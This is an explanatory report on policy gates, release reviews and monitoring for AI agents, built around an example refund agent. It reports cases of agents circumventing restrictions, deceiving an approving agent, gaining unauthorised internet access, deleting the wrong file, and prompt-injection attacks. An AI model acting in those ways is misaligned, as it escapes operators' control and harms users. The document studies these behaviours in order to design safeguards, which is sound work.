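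The signature proves that somebody with access to the key approved those exact values, but not that the manager read the request or that the request was accurate. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) had one AI agent seek approval from another. In its deception tests, the approving agent said yes in 27% of conversations without a false claim and in 40% to 44% of those with one. The comparison is imperfect because some requesting agents refused to deceive, and those agents may also have argued less forcefully. Still, an approval is weak evidence if the approver has only the requester's account. The shop's approval page should take the order history and the customer's earlier refunds directly from the database, and label the agent's summary as written by the agent.

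A lookup is only as reliable as the record it reads. A manager who left yesterday may still be on the list of approvers. An order may change between the lookup and the payment, so the gate should look up the facts as late as it can. Some facts, such as whether the parcel arrived broken, have no record, and the customer's photograph may be the best evidence available.

For facts like these, the shop can audit a random sample. If a share *q* of entries is false and an auditor checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

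1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If 5% of entries are false, checking 50 gives a 92% chance of finding at least one. If 1% are false, the chance is only about 40%, and raising it to 95% would take roughly 300 checks. The auditor has to choose entries at random, because people soon learn which ones get checked. For people, audits raise *p* in the inequality above, while for an agent they mainly help the shop estimate how often a field is wrong and decide whether a rule should depend on it. Audits suit small refunds better than large ones because they happen after the money has been paid out.

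### What a tool's description can establish

The remaining supplier in the table is the tool developer. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a service sends a list of its tools, with each tool's name, description and input format. No central authority checks that the descriptions are accurate. A company that wants a rule such as "never delete anything" first has to work out which tools can delete things, and if there are hundreds of tools, it may give that job to a language model.

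Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how accurately a model can label tools by what each can do, such as read, send, spend or delete. Three people first labelled 120 tools using only the information the developers had supplied. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and tested it on the other 100. The model's full set of labels matched the people's for 69.0% of the tools. The main action matched for 90.0% when missing or extra secondary labels were ignored. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so accuracy on an ordinary collection would probably be higher.

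The errors matter most when they change what a rule does. Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. It did not help more because the model's confidence fell below the threshold for only three of the 120 tools.

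Yan also had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five of them got different action labels on different runs. Ten clear tools got the same labels every time. A gate that stores the first label will be consistent afterwards, but for a difficult tool, another run might have produced a different label.

The human labels came from the same descriptions, so a perfect score would show only that the model interprets descriptions as people do. Both people and the model would mislabel a tool that deletes files but is described as a search function. Yan did not test deliberately misleading descriptions, and concluded that the labelling was not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own. The shop has perhaps a dozen tools, few enough for an engineer to run each one on a test account, record what it changes, and repeat the test whenever the supplier releases a new version.

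## Gates on releasing a model or an agent

Before releasing a new version of the refund agent, the shop can collect evidence that would take too long to gather while a customer waits, such as a security review, a hundred simulated conversations and a trial of each tool on a test account. A release gate checks this evidence, then deploys or blocks the version.

### From build to deployment

The process starts when the shop's engineers submit version 2 of the agent. A build system packages the agent's software, prompt and tool list into an image and computes the image's digest, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the image changes. It signs a provenance record that lists the digest, the source code and the build steps. The testing system signs a second record with the same digest and the test scores. Finally, a security reviewer reads the documentation and signs an approval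 of that digest.

When somebody asks to deploy version 2, the gate's software verifies the signatures and passes the contents of the records to the engine. In Rego, the rule might be:

```
package release

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.signatures_valid
  input.tests.digest == input.build.digest
  input.review.digest == input.build.digest
  input.tests.run == 100
  input.tests.failed <= 2
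  input.review.approver in data.security_reviewers
  time.now_ns() < input.review.expires_ns
}
```

Every line must be true for the gate to allow a build. If a record lacks a field, the line that reads that field has no value, so `allow` keeps its default of `false` and the gate blocks the build. The two digest comparisons stop an engineer from testing one version and deploying another, or from reusing an earlier build's approval for a new build.

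Kubernetes has an admission controller that queries an outside service to decide whether an image may run, and it could apply this rule. Sigstore, an open-source software-signing project, also provides an admission controller that checks signatures and provenance records itself.

A valid signature establishes where an image came from, but the build system will also sign an image that includes a harmful change to the source code. Neither a reviewer's signature nor a manager's approval proves that the person read the material carefully.

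Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* describes similar checks for companies with hundreds of agents. In Foundry, its service for building and running them, administrators can restrict deployments to approved models and exclude preview versions. They can also require trusted images and certain safety filters, and limit the tools and outside addresses that agents may use. A compliance view, announced in November 2026, lists the agents that violate each policy. Developers can also look up which policy an agent failed and what to change.

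These checks mostly concern configuration, which software can read directly, so a team has less room to make false entries than on a form. But checking that an agent has a filter against manipulation does not measure how many attacks the filter stops. Microsoft offers separate evaluations and automated attack tests for that. An agent with an approved model, a trusted image and every required filter could still refund the wrong customers.

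### Turning governance documents into tests

Laws and standards are usually vaguer than "use only approved models". In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) tried to turn such documents into rules that software could check. Their pipeline splits a document into paragraphs and searches them for duties and prohibitions. A language model then fills in a record for each one, stating who must do what, under which conditions and with what exceptions. A second model call checks the records for gaps, a third repairs them, and the pipeline merges duplicates.

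Finally, a model labels each rule as testable or not, where testable means that an objective pass-or-fail check exists. It also labels the kind of evidence needed, such as logs, configuration files or a person's attestation.

| Document | Distinct rules | Testable | Number testable from inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 |
| US risk management framework for AI (NIST) | 117 | 43.6% | 7 |
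| US health privacy rule (HIPAA) | 77 | 85.7% | 31 |
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 75.0% | 7 |

A fifth document brought the total to 427 rules, of which 58.8% were testable. A gate could test only 50 of these by giving the system an input and checking its output. For the other testable rules, it would need evidence about how the company built or runs the system.

The EU AI Act requires companies to verify and document that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough to detect bias. A gate can easily check that the document exists, but someone who understands the data has to judge whether its conclusion is right. The pipeline merged this duty with another, which requires the company's records to explain why it needed sensitive data. If the merged version kept only the second duty's wording, a company could pass by writing an explanation without verifying anything.

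Datla and colleagues say that the generated rules closely match human work, but their results support this much better for finding the relevant passages than for what the rules contain. The pipeline's F1 score for finding passages, which is lowered by both misses and false finds, was between 0.75 and 0.84 out of 1. The average similarity between the pipeline's fields and those filled in by people was only 0.24 to 0.30 out of 1. Different wording may account for some of the gap, and the human annotators did not always agree about whom a rule applied to. But the paper also reports dropped qualifiers and blurred distinctions between "may", "should" and "shall", and a gate that treats "should" as "shall" will refuse builds that the document allows.

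The pipeline processed four documents for about $20, while people would have needed tens of hours. At that price it is useful for drafting a checklist, but an engineer still has to correct the rules and write most of the checks.

Datla and colleagues also turned three of the health privacy rules into filters on an assistant's answers. Violations fell from 34% to 5% over 60 prompts, as scored by a model judge. Two thirds of the prompts disguised a forbidden request or built it up from parts. All three rules could be checked from the text of an answer, which is true of few rules in the other documents.

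### What a passing score shows

The shop's release rule allows at most two failures in 100 tests. If the agent fails a share *f* of the time and the tests are independent, its chance of passing is

P(pass) = (1 − *f*)^100 + 100 *f* (1 − *f*)^99 + 4,950 *f*² (1 − *f*)^98

The three terms are the chances of exactly zero, one and two failures, and 4,950 is the number of ways to pick two tests out of 100. An agent that fails 5% of the time passes with probability

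0.006 + 0.031 + 0.081 ≈ 0.118

or about 12%. If the team can submit it ten times, with fresh tests each time, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − (1 − 0.118)^10 ≈ 0.72

Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. A build system that automatically reruns failed checks will do it overnight.

| True failure rate | Passes on one attempt | Passes at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | over 99.9% |
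| 2% | 68% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 42% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 12% | 72% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 2% |

If a gate allows two failures in 100 tests, a single pass with two failures is therefore good evidence that the agent's true failure rate is below about 6%, but not that it is as low as 2%. An agent that fails 6.2% of the time would still have two or fewer failures about once in 20 attempts. At 1,000 refund requests a day, a 6% failure rate would mean 60 mistakes.

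The shop can limit the number of attempts, record all of them and require a real change to the agent before another try. It could also tighten the threshold. If the gate allowed no failures, the agent that fails 5% of the time would have only a 0.6% chance of passing on a single attempt and about a 6% chance of passing at least once in ten. But an agent that fails 1% of the time would pass on only 37% of its attempts.

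A larger sample avoids most of this trade-off. With a limit of 20 failures in 1,000 tests, the agent that fails 5% of the time has less than one chance in a million of passing, while the agent that fails 1% of the time passes more than 99% of the time. The shop has to pay for ten times as many simulated conversations, but that is probably cheap compared with a bad release.

More tests do not help if the team can study the ones the agent failed. An engineer could add a line to the prompt for each failed conversation and raise the score to 100 out of 100, with little effect on how the agent treats other customers. The shop should hold some tests back from the team and report only whether the agent passed. It also has to replace those tests occasionally, because each pass or fail result gives the team some information about them.

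The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a language model writes the 100 conversations as ten variations on each of ten customers, and the agent either passes or fails all ten variations on a given customer. The gate then has only ten separate tests, and an agent with a 5% failure rate has a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of passing them all.

Even a large, independent sample of tests measures only the kinds of situations it was drawn from. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. When staff began using it, they found failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. One weakness was that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions, which tests designed for shorter tasks may not reveal. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, retrained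 the model and added a monitor that follows whole sessions. It then restored limited access. The shop could similarly release version 2 to 1% of customers and turn each mistake into a new test.

### Changes after approval

An approval applies to the combination of model, prompt, tools and rules that somebody tested. If an engineer edits the prompt in the image, the image's digest changes and the gate blocks the new build until someone supplies new evidence. But the digest covers only the contents of the image. If the agent calls a supplier's model over the network, the supplier may update the model under the same name without changing the digest. A payment service can likewise change what its refund tool does.

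The shop can ask for a fixed, dated version of the model if the supplier offers one. It can also store a digest of each tool's description and block the tool when the description changes. Neither measure detects a tool whose behavior changes while its description stays the same, so the shop also needs to rerun some tests on the live combination of model and tools, perhaps every night.

The expiry date in the release rule also doesn't stop an agent that is already running, because Kubernetes checks an image only when somebody asks to create or change a resource. A separate program has to compare running agents with current approvals. Foundry's compliance view does part of this by reporting on agents that are already deployed.

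Repeating a full security review after every minor prompt edit would be wasteful, so somebody has to decide which changes matter. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reconsiders the safety reports for its most capable models under EU rules at least every six months. It must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or if a new integration increases the risk. Software can enforce the six-month deadline and detect a new integration, but people have to judge whether the integration makes the model more dangerous.

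OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* divides testing similarly. Automated tests keep pace with frequent model updates, and experts run slower, deeper checks to make sure the automated tests measure the right things.

### Release reviews at OpenAI

Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, rely on argued review to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's development into three stages. A model enters the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. The table is based on a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

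| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Before staff can use a model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intended) and how easily the company can monitor it, partly by replaying records of coding work. These tests matter because the model gains access at this stage to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and reviews alerts from the internal stage. Outside groups also test the most capable models.

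Software runs many of these tests, but people decide whether the results are good enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

OpenAI wants the evidence presented as a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable, with evidence for each step. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. For the refund agent, the main claim might be that wrong refunds will cost less than $500 a day. Supporting claims might be that every refund goes through the gate, that the gate enforces the limit, and that the agent rarely misjudges small refunds. A program can check that each claim has a document attached, but a reviewer has to judge whether the documents support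 the claims and whether the argument omits anything, such as refunds paid as store credit.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. The company's current documents are steps towards that standard.

Two decisions about OpenAI's Astra models show why a numerical threshold could not easily replace review. The first was whether Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches that level if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. What counts as "many" or "well-protected" is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence in August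 2026 that Astra might qualify. By then the company had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded in September that the model did qualify. That finding required stronger safeguards but did not rule out a release.

Later that month OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. People can weigh such things together, while the shop's release rule can only check each score against its own limit. However, an outsider can use the shop's rule and the test record to check whether the gate decided correctly, whereas nobody outside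 OpenAI can check its decision against "the bar".

Review also leaves the company judging its own product. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes one response, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring on site. OpenAI's reviewers then have evidence from people who did not build the model, but OpenAI still decides whether to release it.

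Other laboratories' policies also mix fixed rules with judgement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that they typically set times for evaluations and conditions for halting development. A calendar program could enforce the evaluation schedule, but the halting conditions depend on whether "appropriate mitigations" are in place, which somebody has to assess.

### Stopping a model that is already running

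A release decision can turn out to be wrong, and a model can cause harm before anyone considers releasing it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job running a model in the company's research infrastructure and can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system fails closed, meaning that model output stops if the system goes down.

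The infrastructure that runs the models carries out the stop, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. According to 日本時事新聞, the 35-second delay occurs because that infrastructure temporarily reuses earlier permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of such reuse.

The 35 seconds begin only after a person or program decides to stop the job. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But staff took 2.5 hours to stop the job, so cutting the last 35 seconds to zero would have made almost no difference.

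OpenAI now leaves one such decision to software. If monitoring detects that a model in research has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the job and calls the security staff. Software is suited to this decision because whether the model has reached the internet is a yes-or-no question, and training is supposed to run offline.

Other alerts are harder to interpret, and for these the software can pause the work until a person has looked at it. The monitor that OpenAI built for its long-running model can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. A slow review delays the work, but the model stays paused in the meantime. OpenAI's new safety monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing power it needs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

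## What agents do after a refusal

When a gate refuses a tool call, the agent usually gets an error message in place of the tool's result and keeps working. Suppose the shop's agent proposes a $350 refund and the gate refuses it. The agent could ask a manager for approval, tell the customer it can't help, send the same request again, or split it into refunds of $180 and $170. Only some of these responses leave the shop better off than having no gate.

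### Refusals that improve the result

An agent is unlikely to correct a mistake if it gets no sign that it made one. Reddy, Challaram and Basu studied this in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), using the airline tasks of τ²-bench. Many of the tools in those tasks carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids, so an agent that cancels a booking against the policy gets no error. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported a problem.

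Reddy and colleagues put four gates in front of the tools. The first refused cancellations that did not meet the airline's conditions, the second refused changes to the number of passengers, the third checked changes to baggage, and the fourth refused changes to any record the agent had not read. Each gate consulted the database, used no language model and gave a reason for every refusal.

With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% without gates to 42.0% with them. A replication with three times as many runs found almost the same rise, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of the tasks on all five attempts, up from 8% without gates.

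Most of the gain came from tasks in which a gate refused something. On those 26 tasks, success rose by 19.2 percentage points. On the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points, which could be chance. Weighting the two by their shares of the 50 tasks gives the overall gain:

0.52 × 19.2 + 0.48 × 5.0 ≈ 12.4

In one task, the customer gives the agent false information to get a cancellation that the policy does not allow. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so at most once in 16. A clearer prompt would probably not have helped, because the agent was wrong about the booking, not the policy.

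A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, and the gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 21 points. Still, the gates refused something in 43 of the 250 runs, so the stronger model also attempted changes that the rules forbid.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested gates on the same airline tasks, an in-car voice assistant and a medical records agent. In 20% to 52% of ordinary runs without gates, agents broke a rule that software could have checked, even though the prompt contained the full policy. When simulated users tried to manipulate the medical agent, the rate was 62% or 78%, depending on its tools. With gates, the rate was zero by definition, because the study counted violations using the gates' own rules.

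Yu and colleagues avoided that circularity by judging their gate, NOMOS, with a separate set of hand-written rules. Of the changes the airline agent carried out, the share that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and on the retail tasks from 30.8% to 6.9%.

The table compares task success in the three studies. The last column shows whether the difference is larger than chance would usually produce.

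| Study and task | Agent's model | Without gates | With gates | Beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, airline | GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% | yes |
| Reddy and colleagues, airline | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% | barely |
| Hong and colleagues, airline | GPT-4o | 36% | 48% | no |
| Hong and colleagues, airline | GPT-5 | 68% | 70% | no |
| Hong and colleagues, car assistant | GPT-5 | 59% | 72% | yes |
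| Hong and colleagues, medical records | GPT-5 | 59% | 67% | yes |
| Yu and colleagues, airline | Gemma 4 26B | 39.2% | 47.6% | no |
| Yu and colleagues, airline | Llama 3.3 70B | 22.8% | 46.8% | yes |
| Yu and colleagues, retail | Gemma 4 26B | 52.4% | 50.2% | no |

### Correcting a mistake or giving up

In many airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, and the right result is to leave the booking unchanged. An agent that gives up after a refusal passes these tasks, so a higher score does not always mean that the agent found a permitted way to do what the customer wanted.

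With the gate, the Llama agent succeeded in 117 of 250 runs but made only 28 changes across all 250. At least 89 of the successful runs therefore changed nothing, so most of the successes did not require the agent to find another solution. The gate did help the airline, because without it the same agent made 413 changes, 87% of which broke the policy.

The retail results are better evidence that agents can recover. The gate refused 208 calls, 84% of them because the customer had not confirmed the change. The agent still carried out 582 changes, compared with 611 without the gate. It seems to have often asked the customer for confirmation and then tried again.

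Hong and colleagues give a similar explanation after reading their agents' logs. The error message identified the requirement the call had violated, and the agent often used this to find a safer alternative. Their simulated users could also answer questions, so a medical agent that lacked a patient's authorisation could ask for it.

None of the three studies compared an informative refusal with a bare one. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the message may account for part of their gain. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the gates also changed some of the tools. The cancellation tool, for example, required the customer's identity as well as the ticket number, and having to supply it may have made the agent more careful.

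An informative refusal is still a sensible choice for the shop. The message "Refunds over $200 need a manager's approval; use the approval request tool" gives the agent a permitted next step. It also reveals the exact limit, so the shop needs the rule on total refunds to stop the agent from splitting a large refund into smaller ones.

### Which gates help

The gates in the airline experiment differed greatly in precision. Reddy and colleagues counted a refusal as justified if the benchmark's reference solution did not include the refused call. They included a fifth gate, on basic economy bookings, that was not in the main experiment.

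| Gate | Refusals | Justified | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation conditions | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Basic economy bookings | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Read the record first | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |

A gate's effect on task success depends on what happens after each refusal. Let *p* be the gate's precision, *r* the chance that a justified refusal turns a failing run into a success, and *l* the chance that a wrong refusal spoils a run that would have succeeded. If justified refusals never spoil a successful run, the gate raises task success when

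*pr* > (1 − *p*)*l*

For the baggage gate, *p* is about 0.05. Even if every justified refusal turned a failing run into a success, the gate would lower overall task success if more than about 5% of its wrong refusals caused a run to fail. A gate with perfect precision cannot lower task success this way, but it doesn't raise it either if the agent never recovers from a refusal.

Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the improvement. The evidence for this is weaker than the gate's perfect precision suggests, because removing it from the set of five lowered success by only two points. Removing any of the other four, even the passenger gate, which had made no wrong refusals, raised success by three to six points. Differences this small may be chance, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the set as a whole than for any ranking of the gates.

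Gates also do little where the tools already enforce the policy. The retail tools in τ²-bench reject many forbidden changes, such as cancelling an order that is no longer pending. Adding gates to eight retail tasks lowered successful runs from 40 to 37 out of 64, mostly because a bug made a gate refuse corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. On another benchmark of tool use, a gate that checked for calls to nonexistent items never refused anything in 200 tasks. If the shop's payment service already rejects refunds larger than the original payment, repeating that rule in the gate mainly adds another place for a bug.

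Task success can also stay flat because the benchmark does not penalise violations. In Yu and colleagues' retail experiment, 52 of the 239 successful runs without a gate had broken the policy. With the gate, the share of runs that succeeded without a violation rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. If one "yes" from the customer can cover several changes, the figure without the gate is 47.1%, and most of that gain disappears. The benefit to a real shop therefore depends on whether it wants a separate confirmation for each change.

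### The work that a gate prevents

The largest negative effects appeared in AgentDojo, where Yu and colleagues tested their gate against prompt injection. "Ordinary tasks" in the table are runs without an attack.

| Setting | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the gate | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% → 70.0% | 10.0% → 3.6% |
| Banking | 79.2% → 70.8% | 46.5% → 0% |
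| Office workspace | 87.5% → 65.0% | 7.3% → 0% |
| Slack | 90.5% → 14.3% | 70.5% → 0% |

In the Slack setting, the number of tasks the agent completed fell from 19 of 21 to 12, and then to three after the compiler repaired the rule on message recipients. The repair caused more than half of the total loss.

Yu and colleagues attribute the difference between settings to where the agent finds the target of its action. In banking, the user usually names the person to pay, or the account has paid that person before. In Slack, a typical request is to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The agent has to read the messages to find the article's address, which is also how it would find an attacker's address. A rule that accepts only targets the user named rejects both addresses, so the agent has no permitted way to finish the task, and a better error message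 would not help.

The agent completed 34 of 48 ordinary banking runs with the gate and 38 without it, a difference that chance could explain. The gate refused only three calls in those runs, two of them legitimate payments of a bill and the third a refund that the agent had addressed to the user's own account. The rest of the gap came from runs in which the gate refused nothing.

In tests of other defences on the same banking tasks, repeating the user's request to the agent did not reduce the number of ordinary tasks completed, but 31.9% of attacks still succeeded. Choosing a limited set of tools before each task reduced successful attacks to 11.8%, but the agent completed only 58.3% of ordinary tasks. Yu and colleagues' gate stopped more attacks than limiting the tools did, with a smaller loss of ordinary tasks, so it is the better choice for a bank that cannot accept any payment to an attacker.

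The refund agent is closer to the banking case. The customer names the order, and the shop's database contains the card that paid for it. If the shop had the same agent read suppliers' emails and pay their invoices, the targets would come from the emails, and the same kind of rule would refuse much of its work. The staff would then have a strong reason to loosen the rule.

### Stopping too early and trying too long

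Some agents give up when a simple question would be enough. In one of Yu and colleagues' airline runs, a customer confirmed a booking, but a formatting error made the first attempt fail. The agent tried again without asking, and the gate refused because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent only needed to ask the customer to confirm again, but it told the customer that a system restriction prevented the booking and transferred the conversation to a human.

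Other agents have the opposite problem and keep going after a refusal. Reddy and colleagues describe a task that an agent failed in all five attempts because, after repeated refusals from the gate, it kept arguing instead of finding a plan that complied. In two of Yu and colleagues' office runs, an agent under attack kept trying to make forbidden changes until the conversation exceeded the model's limit of about 131,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads. The gate refused 82 calls and let none through, so the attacker gained nothing, but the user's task also failed.

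A wrong refusal can also lead an agent to take a harmful action that it would not otherwise have tried. In another office run under attack, the user had asked the agent to delete file 11. The gate wrongly refused, and the agent then deleted file 1, which neither the user nor the attacker had wanted deleted. The gate allowed this deletion because it treated a 1 from a numbered list in the user's request as a file name.

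The shop can limit these losses by counting refusals. After two or three on the same order, the gate's software could pause the agent and pass the conversation to an employee, with the refused calls and the reasons. The employee would see whether the agent was missing a confirmation or trying to get around the limit.

### Working around a restriction

Capable agents sometimes look for a route that the restriction does not cover. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model, Claude, took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In two of the report's four categories, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some restrictions protected the websites' data, and others limited Claude's own tools. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says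 Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

The report describes cases, so it does not show how often an agent does this after a refusal. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in less than 0.01% of its responses. But an agent may produce hundreds of responses in one session. At a rate of 0.01%, a session of 200 independent responses would have about a 2% chance of including at least one circumvention. Most responses also involve no restriction, so the rate after a refusal could be much higher.

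Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft published the draft on 14 September 2026, and it covers the company's in-house models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well a model would follow it.

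The principle is sound for the refund agent, but applying it takes judgement. After the gate refuses a $350 refund, offering to exchange the item may be good service, while offering $350 in store credit probably evades the limit. Both are calls to other tools, and the agent has to work out which the shop would accept. Training a model to stop at the first refusal would prevent the evasion but also rule out useful second attempts, such as asking the customer for a missing confirmation and resending the request.

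In serious cases, the operator can end the task rather than let the agent decide what to do next. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human, so the agent can't try again. This would be excessive for a refund of $210, but reasonable if the agent tried to bypass the gateway to reach the payment service.

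A program can also correct the proposal itself instead of returning it to the model. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two language models that drafted response plans for 200 real security incidents at a financial-sector organisation. A program checked the plans before an analyst would read them and removed 466 actions that needed an approval nobody had given. The corrected plans still covered as much of the human analysts' work on the same incidents as the original plans had. Putting the policy in the prompt was less reliable. It made one model break the rules much more often and the other slightly less often.

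Automatic correction works best when the rest of the plan is useful without the removed action. If the shop's gate cut a $350 refund to $200 to meet the limit, the customer would still be owed $150, and the agent would have a reason to send it.

After a refusal, an agent still has the same goal. Anthropic observed the same persistence in more serious security incidents, where its models caused problems while still trying to solve the exercises testers had given them. The shop's agent still has an instruction to help a customer who wants $350. The shop should therefore apply the limit to every tool that can give a customer something of value, including store credit, discount codes and replacement orders, and give the agent a working way to reach a manager.

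## Alert and approval fatigue

Suppose the shop gives its agent a tool for asking a manager to approve refunds over $200. Each request pauses the refund until the manager answers. Smaller refunds go through immediately, but the shop's software checks them and alerts the manager to any that look fraudulent. The manager now has to read both the requests and the alerts on top of their other work.

A policy engine passes a case to a person when its rules can't settle it. For example, a shop may want someone with authority to decide on large refunds. The answer may also depend on something the data doesn't record, such as whether a customer's story is plausible. And a rule writer who can't choose between "allow" and "refuse" can always choose "ask", which looks like the cautious option.

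### Why most alerts are false

Imagine a company whose agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, 10 of them harmful. Its gate flags 90% of the harmful calls and 2% of the rest:

0.90 × 10 = 9 harmful calls

0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200 harmless calls

The gate sends reviewers about 209 alerts, of which 9 are real. This means 96% of its alerts are false, even though it classifies 98% of all calls correctly.

In general, let *b* be the share of calls that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful calls that the gate flags and *f* the share of harmless calls that it flags. Then

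precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Catching all 10 harmful calls would raise the gate's precision only from 4.3% to 4.8%. For half the alerts to be real, the gate could flag no more than 0.09% of harmless calls, or about nine a day instead of 200. If harmful calls were ten times as common, the same gate would have a precision of 31%.

People tend to expect an accurate detector to raise mostly true alarms, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to computer intrusion detection in 2000. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, still lists the fallacy among the main causes of alert fatigue, in which people overwhelmed by false alerts start to miss real ones.

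Reading 209 alerts at two minutes each would take about seven hours. A reviewer who dismissed them all unread would be right 96% of the time.

### Alerts in security operations

Security teams have worked under these conditions for decades. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts from network monitoring at an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack.

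The detection software had worked correctly in most of the others. In 49% of cases, a rule had correctly matched the activity it described, but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Another 27% were failed attacks. The shop's equivalent of the first group is a $350 refund that the customer is plainly owed. The rule correctly sends it to the manager, who correctly approves it, so fixing bugs in the rule would not shorten the queue.

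Despite their number, the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in those years. The figures come from a single centre with an unusually open network, and from 2020 a router handled some of the alerts automatically, so the team did not have to read them all.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* tested what false alarms do to the people who read them.

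In a 2023 experiment, 51 volunteers each judged 50 alarms about logins from two distant cities within an implausibly short time. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer. A median of 33% of the alarms its members passed on for investigation were real, compared with 80% in the other group. Both groups caught similar shares of the real attacks.

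Most of the drop in precision comes from the higher share of false alarms, not from poorer judgement. People who see six false alarms for every real one will pass on more false ones even if they are just as careful. If the second group had made errors at the same rates as the first, about 39% of the alarms it passed on would have been real, close to its actual average of 42%. Both groups judged about three quarters of their alarms correctly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that false alarms take up time, but only weak evidence that they damage judgement within an hour. An earlier study of phishing emails did find that people detected a smaller share of attacks when attacks were rarer, but the effect appeared only when 99% of the emails were harmless.

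### A dangerous command among routine ones

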